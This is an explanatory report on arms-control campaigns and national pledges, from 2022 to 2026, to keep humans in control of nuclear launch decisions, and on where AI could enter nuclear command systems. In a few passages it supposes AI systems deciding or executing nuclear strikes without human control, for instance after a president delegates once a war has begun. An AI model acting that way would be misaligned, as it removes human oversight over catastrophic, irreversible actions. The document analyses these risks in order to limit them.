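# Campaigns to keep humans in control of nuclear launch decisions

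## How nuclear launch decisions are made and where AI could enter

Since about 2021, arms-control groups have pressed the states that possess nuclear weapons to promise that humans, not artificial intelligence (AI) systems, will decide whether to use them. The groups include the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the Arms Control Association in Washington and the European Leadership Network in London. Most of these states have accepted this narrow principle. China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States have affirmed some version of it, according to the Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance* (2026), and India and Pakistan have made similar statements.

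The campaigners and the experts around them disagree over whether it is enough that a human gives the order. Erin Dumbacher, who worked on the US–Chinese version of the promise while in government, describes the US president in *Who Can Start a Nuclear War?* as the final check on the armed forces, the intelligence agencies and all their machines. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, in *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* (2026), says it is not enough to ask about human control. In its view, it is unclear what such control means when leaders rely on AI-generated assessments, or when AI has left them so little time to decide that they have to. The Arms Control Association's *AI and Nuclear Command* (2026) also argues for agreements that turn the principle into working safeguards. These views are closer than they look, since Dumbacher also thinks the main danger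 from AI is false information entering the command system. But asking governments for a promise about the final order is different from asking them for rules on everything that comes before it, and choosing between the two requires some knowledge of those earlier steps.

Much of the diplomacy takes place under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, whose members review it at periodic conferences. The treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States), which diplomats call the P5. India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan also have nuclear weapons but are outside the treaty.

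### The command system

Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) consists of the people, procedures, sensors, computers and links that a state uses to detect an attack, decide on a response and send launch orders. This section uses the US system as its example because the US government publishes a good deal about it. *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus* (Su, Wan and colleagues, 2025) points out that the structure of NC3 elsewhere is opaque and varies a lot between states.

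The American system for controlling nuclear weapons developed piece by piece, without an overall design. *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026) traces it back to the 1950s, when the United States and Canada built a line of radars around the Arctic and the Air Force linked its warning and air-defence centres through one of the first computer networks. Later decades added satellites, airborne command posts and more radars, mostly one programme at a time, and the last large upgrade came in the 1980s. Some estimates put the total at 250 separate systems, and the Congressional Budget Office expects the Pentagon to spend $154 billion on maintaining and modernising them between 2025 and 2034, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2025) on NC3. The question of AI therefore arises while the Pentagon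 is rebuilding a system that has used computers from the start.

The command system must meet what officials call the "always/never" requirement. Forces must always be able to carry out a launch the president orders, whatever the conditions, and no weapon may ever go off by accident or without presidential authority. These two demands conflict because anything that makes a launch faster and more reliable tends to remove an obstacle that might have stopped a mistaken one.

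### In, on and out of the loop

The terms for human involvement come from the debate over autonomous weapons. A human is *in the loop* when a system cannot act until a person approves. The US Department of Defense adopted a similar definition in 2012 for weapons that need an operator to select and authorise specific targets. A human is *on the loop* when the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it, and *out of the loop* when the system acts without any human involvement. A missile force with a human on the loop would fire unless somebody intervened in time, which is why the promises about nuclear weapons refer to a human in the loop or to human control.

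None of these labels describes decision-support software, which sorts information, assesses threats or proposes options but leaves the decision to a person. A president who orders a strike because a program has reported an attack with high confidence is just as much in the loop as one whose officers have examined the radar returns. The worry about such software is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output over one's own judgement or contrary evidence. In *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* (2025), Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who ran the Pentagon's first joint AI centre, expects this bias to worsen under time pressure, ambiguity and extreme stress, all of which would be present in a nuclear alert.

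### Older and newer kinds of AI

People in this debate use the word "AI" for software of very different ages. Rule-based software follows instructions that programmers wrote beforehand, such as to raise an alert if a sensor reading meets certain conditions. The same input always gives the same output, so engineers can trace how the program reached a result. *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Command, Control & Communications* (Mishra and Reiner, 2025) places missile early-warning software in this group, along with expert systems, which apply rules to a store of specialist knowledge. Security planners have historically preferred programs like these for nuclear work because they can predict and verify what the programs will do.

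In machine learning, programmers supply examples and an algorithm finds patterns in them, such as those that distinguish a missile from an aircraft. Deep learning, the branch behind most recent progress, uses networks with many layers and does well on images and signals. It could pick out mobile missile launchers in satellite pictures, flag strange sensor readings, or predict which component of a communications link will fail next. However, it is hard to explain why a trained network gave a particular answer. There have also been few nuclear crises, and Su and colleagues describe the resulting lack of training data as a common concern. Test launches show how a missile appears to sensors, but Dumbacher still considers good data for an early-warning model hard to produce.

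Large language models (LLMs), the technology behind ChatGPT, learn from very large amounts of text and generate text in reply. In a command system they could condense intelligence reports, scan diplomatic messages for signs of rising tension, or draft options for a commander. AI agents can also plan and carry out a series of actions towards a goal, with little or no supervision. Mishra and Reiner expect teams of agents to merge intelligence from many sources and to generate and compare courses of action in seconds. Shanahan objects to agents near nuclear operations because directing them towards a task is much easier than enforcing what they must not do.

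### From detection to launch

Satellites in the US Space-Based Infrared System detect the heat of a missile's engines within minutes of liftoff. Ground radars in California, Alaska, Massachusetts, Greenland and the United Kingdom then track the missile through the middle of its flight. Rule-based software already does much of this work. It identifies the launch, calculates the trajectory and passes both to human operators, who have to validate them.

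Machine learning could improve this stage, and some of the work is public. Rana Agahi's *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis* (2026) describes software that the defence contractor Northrop Grumman was developing in 2024 to help the US Space Force reduce false missile tracks. The software uses an object's speed, shape and altitude to assess whether it is likely to be a missile. Other programs could compare the infrared signature of a suspected launch with those of known missiles, or detect when a sensor starts to malfunction. Detecting malfunctions matters because technical faults caused several past false alarms, including one in 1983, when a Soviet warning system reported American missiles that did not exist.

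Officers must then assess whether the signals amount to an attack, using data collated by the Integrated Tactical Warning/Attack Assessment system. The system's main protection against error is dual phenomenology, the rule that two independent sensors working on different physical principles, usually infrared and radar, must agree. For example, sunlight that triggers a false alarm on an infrared satellite will not produce a radar echo.

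Some AI is on the public record here too. NORAD, the joint US–Canadian command that warns of attacks on North America, has a program called Pathfinder that fuses data from more than 300 military, commercial and government sensors, previously held in separate systems, into one picture. In September 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced plans for technology that would combine satellite, radar and other intelligence and find connections that analysts might miss. Such fusion has obvious appeal but is in slight tension with dual phenomenology. If one model processed both the infrared and the radar data before any officer saw them, a flaw in that model could corrupt both, and the two sources would no longer be independent as the rule requires. Agahi argues that software may also be good at recognising a launch but poor at telling whether it is a threat, because that depends on the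 political and military situation.

If the warning survives these checks, the president joins an emergency conference with the Secretary of Defense and senior commanders, where the military's role is to advise. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) on the command of nuclear forces cites General John Hyten, then head of US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for nuclear operations. He described his job as giving advice, while the president had the authority to order a launch. The conference is a natural place to use AI for decision support. A program could estimate the adversary's intentions, estimate the probability that the warning is real, or rank the possible responses. In its 2025 statement to Congress, Strategic Command said it would use AI "to enable and accelerate human decision-making" and keep AI subordinate to people.

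The president then chooses, and under the doctrine of sole authority, no one else in the United States can order the use of nuclear weapons or has to agree to it, including Congress. In *All the King's Weapons*, Knight-Boyle (2025) dates the doctrine's first written form to a 1948 National Security Council document and finds that the Pentagon restated it in 2024. The doctrine rests largely on policy tradition, and its usual legal justification is the president's constitutional role as commander in chief.

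The president chooses from plans that military staffs prepare long in advance, with targets nominated, vetted and selected by Strategic Command and the regional commands. AI could therefore affect the options months before any crisis. Dumbacher thinks nuclear planning is one of the likelier places for machine learning in the current modernisation, along with early warning and the merging of intelligence data. She says most of the other upgrades only replace analogue equipment with digital.

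An order also has to be authentic. The president has a card with codes that prove the person giving the order is the president. After Ronald Reagan was shot in 1981, hospital staff threw away the clothes that held his card, and the FBI had to recover it from the rubbish. AI is more likely to enter this step through deception than by checking codes, since it can now fabricate a leader's voice or face. Congress seems to have had this step in mind in late 2024, when it wrote into the annual defence act that AI should not compromise the validation of messages from command authorities.

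Command centres turn the order into an Emergency Action Message and send it to missile silos, bombers and submarines. The message can travel by land line, undersea cable, satellite or aircraft, because any of these routes might already have been destroyed. Automation at this stage dates back to at least the early 1960s, when the United States developed a rocket that would broadcast launch codes if leaders had no other way to transmit them. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system later relied on rockets for a similar purpose. AI could help to spot a failing link or a cyberattack on the network, but that is fundamentally different from giving it any power to originate a message.

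Crews carry out the order. Since the 1960s, electronic locks known as permissive action links have prevented the unauthorised use of US weapons. The crews are in the loop because a launch needs their action, but they must carry out every legal order. They can ask whether an order is genuine and lawful but have no say in whether the warning behind it was true, so if the assessment and the conference miss an error, probably nothing later will stop it.

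### The minutes available

An intercontinental missile takes roughly thirty minutes to fly from Russia to the continental United States. Detecting the launch, checking it against other sensors and passing the warning up the chain of command take up part of that time, and Dumbacher describes the time left for the president as "only a few moments".

The time pressure comes mostly from launch on warning, the option of firing back after sensors report an attack but before the enemy's warheads land. It lets a country use its land-based missiles before an attacker can destroy them in their silos. US departments tend to call it "launch under attack", a term that Su and colleagues find misleading because American missiles would still leave before anything had exploded. US policy allows launch on warning but does not require it. A president may instead "ride out" the attack, absorbing a catastrophic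 strike and retaliating with the forces that survive, which would give more time to find out whether the alarm was real. American officials believe that China may also be moving towards launch on warning, and Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel of China's missile force, said in 2020 that his country could react "within a few minutes".

It is hard to predict whether AI would ease this pressure. Su and colleagues note that faster processing could give leaders more time to respond. But it could equally lead commanders to expect faster answers, so that the minutes saved early in the process would be lost at the end. Shanahan grants that better warning could be stabilising, but concludes that the risks of much shorter timelines or less human involvement probably outweigh the benefits.

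Dumbacher also points out that in some scenarios leaders would have days or weeks to decide. Most analysts, he writes, now worry less about a massive surprise attack than about miscalculation or escalation during a conventional war. In that kind of crisis, the infrared satellites matter less than intelligence about what the other side is doing and why.

### What is known about current use

Published accounts of how much AI the launch chain already contains seem to contradict each other. In September 2025, Mishra and Reiner described AI tools being used in monitoring, detection, maintenance and training, but they counted rule-based software as AI. Shanahan wrote the same month that there was no evidence that any nuclear state even intended to integrate AI directly into its NC3 systems or formal decision procedures. The claim about intentions was too strong, since Strategic Command had told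 Congress earlier that year of opportunities for "adopting AI/ML into the nuclear systems architecture" (ML being machine learning). A year later, the Nuclear Threat Initiative described AI as beginning to enter parts of the nuclear enterprise. The US projects with public details, such as Pathfinder and Northrop Grumman's tracking software, are used for warning and assessment, not for choosing a response or releasing a weapon.

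Shanahan is all but certain that AI will enter the conventional sensors, intelligence tools and planning networks that feed into nuclear decisions. He considers LLMs an underestimated risk because US agencies were already trying them out for other work. An analyst might use one to prepare a routine assessment, which then informs a second assessment that reaches the president's advisers, with no mention of the model in either. A commander could then assure the president in good faith that the launch system contained no AI, while briefing from a paper that an analyst had drafted with an LLM.

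## What the nuclear-armed states have promised

Seven of the nine nuclear-armed states have publicly accepted, in some form, that humans should control decisions on the use of nuclear weapons. These pledges appear in national strategies, conference papers, speeches and press summaries of meetings. None is a treaty, and none includes a way to check compliance. Some would require human involvement in preparing at least the most important assessments that reach a president, while others cover only the president's final choice.

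### The first pledges

The proposal for such a pledge goes back to the US National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, an official panel led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google. According to the Arms Control Association, the commission recommended in 2021 that key states affirm that "only human beings can authorize employment of nuclear weapons" ("employment" is the military term for use). It also wanted the United States to discuss AI's effect on crisis stability in separate talks with Russia and China.

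In the ChinaTalk interview *Nukes and AI*, Chris McGuire, who worked for the commission and then at the White House, says he suggested in mid-2021 that the government rule out using AI for nuclear decisions. He remembers Defense Department officials finding this odd and asking why anyone would use AI that way. In his telling, the sentence got into the government's nuclear policy review almost because those officials had more pressing matters. Pranay Vaddi, a former senior director for arms control on the National Security Council, also recalls that nuclear specialists felt they had enough problems without AI. The promise seems to have constrained the Pentagon little, since nobody there was proposing to do what it ruled out.

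Britain published the first such promise in June 2022. In its Defence Artificial Intelligence Strategy, the government promised to maintain "human political control of our nuclear weapons" at all times and encouraged the other nuclear-weapon states to make similar commitments. The promise would hold "regardless of any use of AI in our strategic systems", which left the government free to put AI into those systems.

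Within weeks, France, the United Kingdom and the United States made a joint pledge in *Principles and responsible practices for Nuclear Weapon States* (2022), a working paper dated 29 July for the NPT review conference that opened in New York on 1 August. In paragraph 5(vii), they promised to "maintain human control and involvement for all actions critical to informing and executing" their "sovereign decisions concerning nuclear weapons employment". The promise is one of nine measures for reducing nuclear risk, and it was addressed to all the treaty's members, most of which have no nuclear weapons.

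The paper never mentions AI, though people now routinely cite paragraph 5(vii) as a pledge about it. The three governments introduced the promise with the words "Consistent with long-standing policy", which suggests they believed they were already keeping it and could continue to do so without changing anything. Paragraph 5(v) may matter just as much for AI. In it, the governments promised to keep procedures that give leaders "sufficient time" in a crisis to learn the facts and weigh their options. Faster software could either relieve or worsen that time pressure.

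The paper was also an unlikely text for all of the P5 to sign. It opens by reaffirming a January 2022 joint statement in which the leaders of all five states agreed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. The same paragraph then condemns Russia's "unprovoked and unlawful war of aggression against Ukraine" and calls on it to stop its "irresponsible and dangerous nuclear rhetoric". Russia could hardly have endorsed that, whatever it thought of human control, and China did not sign either. A working paper commits only the governments that submit it, but the three offered their list as a source of measures that the conference as a whole "could endorse".

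In October 2022 the Biden administration included an American version of the pledge in its Nuclear Posture Review, a periodic statement of US nuclear policy. It promised to keep a human "in the loop", in all cases, for "all actions critical to informing and executing decisions by the President" to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Vaddi calls this the first such policy among the P5 and says that Britain and France adopted versions of it later that year. But the British strategy came out four months before the US review, and the joint paper more than two months before. McGuire's account suggests a possible explanation, that American officials were working on their sentence well before they published it.

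McGuire also thinks the Americans gave up little. He calls it "profoundly wrong" to sum up the policy as a ban on AI in NC3, and he expects AI to be used throughout the command system, with great benefit to early warning. He thinks the restriction applies to the decision to use the weapons. The published wording is broader and also covers "informing" the president. It still allows the uses he expects, since a government can use AI for a task and keep a person involved in it. None of the pledges excludes AI from any part of a nuclear command system.

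### Seoul and Lima

In 2024 the three-power wording reappeared in a document explicitly about AI, the Blueprint for Action. It came out of a summit hosted by South Korea, one of a series of intergovernmental meetings on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM). The Blueprint calls it "especially crucial" to keep human control and involvement in nuclear matters, and repeats the 2022 phrase about informing and executing decisions almost word for word. The Arms Control Association lists the United States, Britain, France and Pakistan as the nuclear-armed states that endorsed it; China declined to do so.

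On 16 November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping met in Lima during an Asia-Pacific summit. The White House announced that they had affirmed the need for humans to keep control over "the decision to use nuclear weapons". The affirmation does not mention AI either, but it comes in a paragraph about AI, and the next sentence in the US text is about developing military AI "in a prudent and responsible manner". Dawn, a Pakistani newspaper, made the connection explicit, reporting an agreement that human beings "and not artificial intelligence" should make the decision.

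China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published two accounts of the meeting on 17 November. The main one, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), has the same nuclear sentence as the US readout, except that the presidents "stressed" the need for human control rather than "affirmed" it. It has no sentence on military AI and omits a passage in the US text about addressing the risks of AI systems. A few hours later, a ministry spokesperson released a fuller version, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), which is very close to the final US text. It uses "affirmed" and includes both missing passages, placing them among the "common understandings" that the presidents reached. Since the ministry used both verbs on the same day, the difference between them probably means nothing.

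American officials disagree on whether to call the result an agreement. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, called it one and said it was the first time the two countries had made this statement, according to a White House transcript. Vaddi says he "wouldn't call it an agreement", although getting the same sentence into both readouts counts as a success by the standards of US–Chinese arms control. Vaddi's description fits the form better, because the sentence appears in two press summaries that the governments wrote separately, and neither president took on a legal obligation.

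Sullivan told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing control of nuclear weapons to AI, but he worried that in the longer term two nuclear powers with advanced AI would be able to agree on almost nothing about either technology. The sentence was a simple principle to start from, though he had no assurance that the incoming Trump administration would do anything with it.

The United States had worked for a couple of years to get China's commitment, according to Vaddi, and McGuire says that winning it was part of the plan when they drafted the American commitment. There was little earlier diplomacy to build on. According to *Trump Claims to Discuss Arms Control in China* (Davenport, 2026), the two governments briefly resumed official talks on nuclear arms in November 2023, but China broke off talks on reducing nuclear risk in July 2024, citing US arms sales to Taiwan. Their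 first formal talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, are not believed to have covered nuclear decisions. The United States Institute of Peace (USIP), a research body funded by Congress, notes that China had never made such a statement before Lima.

It is unclear why China held back until then, and neither Chinese account gives a reason. At Sullivan's briefing, a reporter asked what had changed since Beijing's recent refusal to sign the Seoul document. Sullivan said he could not speak to China's decision-making. When pressed, he said only that there had been no agreement when the presidents met at Woodside, California, in 2023 and that there was one now.

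Several explanations are plausible. China has long resisted formal nuclear discussions with Washington on the grounds that its arsenal is far smaller (Renshaw and Hunnicutt, 2026, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*). McGuire says Chinese officials are rarely willing to say anything about nuclear policy. The 2022 wording had also first appeared in a paper attacking Russia, China's close partner. The Lima sentence is much narrower than the Seoul one, and China could accept it without saying anything about its warning systems or how it transmits orders. China accepted the short wording within months of refusing the long one, which fits this last explanation. However, the Blueprint deals with military AI in general, and China may have objected to some other part of it.

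### Statements since Lima

After Lima, Russia was the only member of the P5 without a pledge of its own. In December 2024 it commented on UN General Assembly resolution 79/239, which concerns military AI, and called human control over AI-equipped weapons "an important constraint". It added that the human decision-maker is responsible for a decision to use force. Russia was commenting on weapons in general and made no specific promise about nuclear ones. It also opposed putting terms such as "meaningful human control" and "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability" into international agreements, because international law does not clearly define them. Russia therefore accepts a principle of human control but rejects most of the terms that other governments might use to define it.

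Pakistan replied to the same resolution in almost the opposite spirit. It noted that some states had committed to "meaningful human control over nuclear weapons employment decisions", said it supported the principle, and urged all nuclear-weapon states to endorse it. Strictly speaking, this supports other countries' promises, and "nuclear-weapon states" under the NPT means the P5, which excludes Pakistan. Pakistan's endorsement of the Seoul Blueprint is the firmer commitment.

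China returned to the subject in a November 2025 white paper on arms control, writing that human beings must "take the ultimate responsibility" and that "all relevant weapons systems" must be under human control, to prevent unauthorised actions. Unlike the Lima sentence, this is a unilateral statement of Chinese policy, but it does not single out nuclear weapons. It is mainly about weapons acting without authority and would not obviously apply to software that only gives advice.

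India followed in February 2026, when its foreign secretary, Vikram Misri, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva, the UN-linked forum for negotiating arms-control treaties, that "decisions regarding nuclear weapons will remain under human control". Taken literally, this goes further than the Lima sentence, because it could cover decisions to raise the weapons' alert level or move them in a crisis, as well as decisions to use them. But it is one line in a speech, and Misri may not have intended the distinction.

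Governments made another round of promises in the nuclear policy reports they submitted to the NPT review conference of April and May 2026. Russia's report, in an unofficial machine translation, gives human involvement and judgement a "decisive role in the field of nuclear weapons", with strict oversight by the country's top military and political leaders. This is Russia's first pledge specifically about nuclear weapons in the Arms Control Association's list. France referred back to its 2022 commitment. The Trump administration promised to keep a human in the loop, in all cases, "for informing and executing the President's decisions to initiate or terminate" nuclear use. The US pledge has survived a change of president and party, and Congress has written a version of the principle into the defence act for 2025.

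The Arms Control Association's list, last reviewed in July 2026, has no entry for Israel or North Korea. Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons, so it could hardly make a public promise about who would decide to use them. North Korea's absence does not prove that its government has rejected the principle of human control.

### Trump and Xi

Donald Trump and Xi met three times in 2026, but the published accounts of those meetings do not repeat the Lima sentence. Before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, Chatham House's *Xi and Trump won't discuss China's growing nuclear arsenal* (2026) raised the possibility of the two leaders reaffirming the commitment and perhaps going further, for instance by discussing how to handle AI errors and how to communicate in an emergency caused by AI.

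Trump said he raised "denuclearization" at the Beijing meeting and got a very positive response. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, did not mention nuclear arms control in his statement afterwards. Davenport's comparison of the two governments' accounts includes nothing on human control of nuclear use. The Trump administration reaffirmed the US pledge at the NPT conference that same month, so the omission in Beijing does not indicate a change in American policy.

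The presidents came closer to the subject when Xi visited Washington in September. The Business Times' *'Under human control'* (2026) reports that Xi urged that AI remain under human control, while Trump resisted curbs on the technology. They agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents, which is similar to what Chatham House had suggested. The two militaries also agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. But the Chinese list of outcomes, Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), has no item on nuclear decisions.

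The record of their third meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, is more confusing. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", using the new abbreviation. He also said both sides agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports that he counted this among the trip's main achievements.

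If Bessent's account is accurate, the two countries have made the Lima affirmation wider in one respect and looser in another. It is wider because major military operations include nuclear strikes and also many conventional attacks that the 2024 sentence did not cover. It is looser because being involved in a decision is less than controlling it. Bessent's first formulation, taken literally, has the AI making the decisions, though the phrasing of a television interview should not be given too much weight. The larger difficulty is that China has published nothing similar, whereas in Lima both governments published the same sentence. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), only Xi calls for the two countries to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", and he does not mention military operations. *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026),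 a longer account in Chinese, adds that Trump proposed cooperation on superintelligence, agriculture and energy, but it contains no military pledge either.

Vladimir Putin joined Trump and Xi in Shenzhen for a three-way summit on the same day. Their declaration, in Xinhua's *Full text* (2026), reaffirms that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. It also commits the three countries to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but they gave no date for it. The declaration has no clause on AI or human control. All three governments had already separately accepted some form of the principle of human control, so this was perhaps their easiest opportunity yet to state it together. Trump and Xi plan to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

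### What each wording covers

The pledges look alike in summary, but they apply to different parts of the launch sequence. Read literally, they compare as follows.

| Pledge | Form | Key words | Warning and advice | Choice to use | Sending and carrying out the order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, June 2022 | National strategy | "human political control of our nuclear weapons" | Not mentioned | Yes | Probably |
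| United States, Britain and France, July 2022 | NPT working paper | "all actions critical to informing and executing" decisions | Yes, where "critical" | Assumed | Yes, where "critical" |
| United States, October 2022 | National policy review | Human "in the loop" for the same actions | Yes, where "critical" | Yes, by the president | Yes, where "critical" |
| REAIM Blueprint, 2024 | Summit document | Same as July 2022 | Yes, where "critical" | Assumed | Yes, where "critical" |
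| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Separate readouts | "the decision to use nuclear weapons" | No | Yes | No |
| Russia, December 2024 | Comment to the UN | Human control an "important constraint" | No | Not specific to nuclear weapons | Weapons in general |
| Pakistan, reply to resolution 79/239 | Comment to the UN | "nuclear weapons employment decisions" | Only through the Blueprint | Yes | Only through the Blueprint |
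| China, November 2025 | White paper | "all relevant weapons systems" | No | Not specific to nuclear weapons | Weapons in general |
| India, February 2026 | Speech | "decisions regarding nuclear weapons" | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| Russia, 2026 | Report to NPT conference | "decisive role" for human judgement | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| United States, May 2026 | Report to NPT conference | "informing and executing the President's decisions" | Yes | Yes, by the president | Yes |

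The largest difference comes from the word "informing", which extends the three-power statement and the US pledges to the satellites and radars that detect a launch, the officers who assess whether it is an attack, and the conference that advises the president. Under the Lima sentence, a government could let AI merge the sensor data, judge that an attack was under way and recommend a response without any officer checking its work, as long as a person then made the decision. The three-power statement would also require human involvement at each critical point before the decision.

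How much this adds depends on the word "critical", which the three governments did not define. An officer's confirmation of a missile warning surely counts. It is less clear whether an intelligence assessment from the previous week or a war plan from the previous year would, although either might shape a president's decision. The Arms Control Association finds no agreed definitions or guidelines for AI in nuclear operations, so each government decides for itself which actions are critical and how much a person must do to be "involved".

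The word "executing" covers what happens after the decision. Vaddi gives the example of a president who approves a single option for destroying an enemy's nuclear forces, after which autonomous weapons already in the region find and strike the individual targets. He stresses that no US nuclear delivery system works this way today, and he is thinking about thirty years ahead. This arrangement would satisfy the Lima sentence, because a human decided to use the weapons, but it would be hard to reconcile with a promise of human control over all actions critical to executing that decision.

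The former officials seem to read the American promise more narrowly than it is worded. McGuire considers human control essential for the initial decision to use nuclear weapons. Once a nuclear war has begun, he expects leaders to delegate, and he thinks AI might then make many decisions, possibly including further decisions to use nuclear weapons. The Nuclear Posture Review makes no such exception. Its promise applies "in all cases" and covers both decisions to begin nuclear use and decisions to end it, which only matter once a war has started.

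The American wording has also changed slightly. In 2022 the Biden administration promised a human in the loop for "all actions critical to" informing and executing the president's decisions. The Trump administration's 2026 version omits the quoted phrase and promises a human in the loop for informing and executing those decisions. This could strengthen the commitment, because officials can no longer exempt an action by calling it less than critical. But one person somewhere in the warning process might be enough to satisfy the new wording, so the change could equally weaken it. The Arms Control Association treats the new sentence as a reaffirmation of the old policy, and the drafters may just have wanted a shorter sentence.

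## The case for a shared pledge, and the groups that press it

Each government has written its own version of the promise, but no single text commits the whole P5, let alone all nine nuclear-armed states, and campaigners want one that does. In July 2026, Daryl Kimball, director of the Arms Control Association, asked nuclear-armed states to commit to human control over any decision to use nuclear weapons, "either through coordinated action or in a binding agreement" (Kimball 2026, *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War*). He calls the human-in-the-loop principle necessary but "clearly insufficient". Other advocates also tend to defend a shared promise as a place to start.

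### Why start with a simple promise

The United States, at least, would give up little by making the promise. McGuire, who suggested the American version, argues in the ChinaTalk interview that taking the decision away from people would add substantial risk "for minimal benefit". The president would have a very stressful few minutes, but the government has prepared for that and for an attack that kills the country's leaders. McGuire also expects American crews to carry out a valid order, so their commanders would gain little by automating the chain below the president.

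Other states may give up more by making the pledge. McGuire thinks an automated system might suit Russia, because he believes its leaders trust their own forces less and cannot be sure that orders would get through after a strike on Moscow. Any state that fears losing its leaders in a first strike has some reason to want weapons that can fire without them, so the states that give up the least by pledging are also the least tempted to break the pledge.

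The pledge also requires little of rivals, who would not have to cut their arsenals, admit inspectors or reveal how their command systems work. The Center for AI Policy's *Biden and Xi's Statement on AI and Nuclear* argues that limits on non-nuclear autonomous weapons would be much harder to agree on, because automation can give an army a decisive advantage in battle. Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, suspects there may be more room for agreement on AI in nuclear forces than on other nuclear questions or other uses of AI. Diplomacy on those other nuclear questions is going badly. New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a successor, and the NPT review conference that spring ended without an agreed document. Perry World House also plays down the worry that AI changes too fast for diplomacy, since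 armed forces take years to absorb a new technology.

The strongest moral argument for the pledge is that it rules out a machine that starts a nuclear war by itself. Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* argues that a machine trained on the doctrine of the time might have escalated three Cold War crises, though it accepts that a very good one might have advised restraint. In 1962, almost all of John F. Kennedy's advisers recommended air strikes on the Soviet positions in Cuba, but he chose a naval quarantine and secret diplomacy. In September 1983, Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet watch officer, decided that a warning of five American missiles was false because a real attack would almost certainly have been much larger. That November, Soviet forces readied nuclear weapons in response to a NATO exercise called Able Archer, and Leonard Perroots, a US Air Force general, advised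 his superiors not to do the same.

However, only Kennedy was deciding whether to use force. Petrov was assessing a warning and Perroots was giving advice, and a government could replace both of them with software under the Biden–Xi affirmation. It probably could not do so under the 2022 three-power statement, which covers actions critical to "informing" a decision. The Petrov and Perroots cases therefore support a broader promise than the one Biden and Xi made in Lima.

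Advocates also hope that an easy promise will lead to harder talks. Chris Meserole, who helped start the unofficial US–Chinese dialogue described below, recalled that useful norms against nuclear proliferation began between two powers and then spread, and he hoped that norms for AI would do the same. In May 2026 the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, recommended that Trump reaffirm human control and then move discussion of AI in nuclear operations to the working level, where experts could deal with the details (CNAS 2026).

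The results so far are mixed. India and Russia made their own pledges about nuclear weapons after Lima, although nothing shows that Lima was the reason. Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026) reports that Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a government dialogue on AI. Talks about AI have followed the Lima promise, but none are publicly known to have covered its use in nuclear command. Kimball said in July that the major nuclear-weapon states had still held no sustained discussions about how to put the human-in-the-loop principle into practice.

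### How the proposal grew

The earliest prominent call for the pledge came from an official American body, the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, rather than from a protest movement. The commission made its recommendation in 2021, when researchers were already worried about the speed of automated warfare. That January, CNAS (2021) had noted that both Chinese and American scholars expected AI to push fighting beyond the pace of human control.

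In a review of British writing on AI and nuclear weapons, the European Leadership Network suggested that the P5 "could formulate a collective pledge" to preserve human involvement in critical decisions about the weapons. It also wanted them to go beyond high-level principles and work out practical rules together. In the network's main study, *AI and nuclear command, control and communications*, Saltini (2023) went further and called for a moratorium on putting high-risk AI models into nuclear command systems until the nuclear-weapon states had agreed on how to assess the risks. For less risky models, she proposed that governments concentrate on keeping humans in control while unofficial experts discuss how to assure human oversight in practice.

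Depp and Scharre (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Stability*, hoped that Russia and China would join the promise that the United States, Britain and France had made. If Russia and China refused, Washington should set an example by making its own policy more precise. It should explicitly reject any "dead hand", a system with a standing order to launch if the leadership is destroyed, and promise never to put nuclear weapons on drones that can return to base. A person who launches a nuclear missile has decided on a nuclear strike, but a person could send a nuclear-armed drone on patrol without having made that decision. Its operators might then lose contact with it. The US military lost control of a secret RQ-170 drone over Afghanistan in 2011, and Iran ended up with the aircraft.

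In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (June 2026), Scharre and Depp saw "modest progress" so far. They called China's agreement in Lima a valuable first step but said much work remained. They also thought the Pentagon was giving low priority to AI in nuclear operations because it was concentrating on intelligence analysis, planning and office work. That low priority gives governments time to write rules, but it also means few senior officials have a pressing reason to do so.

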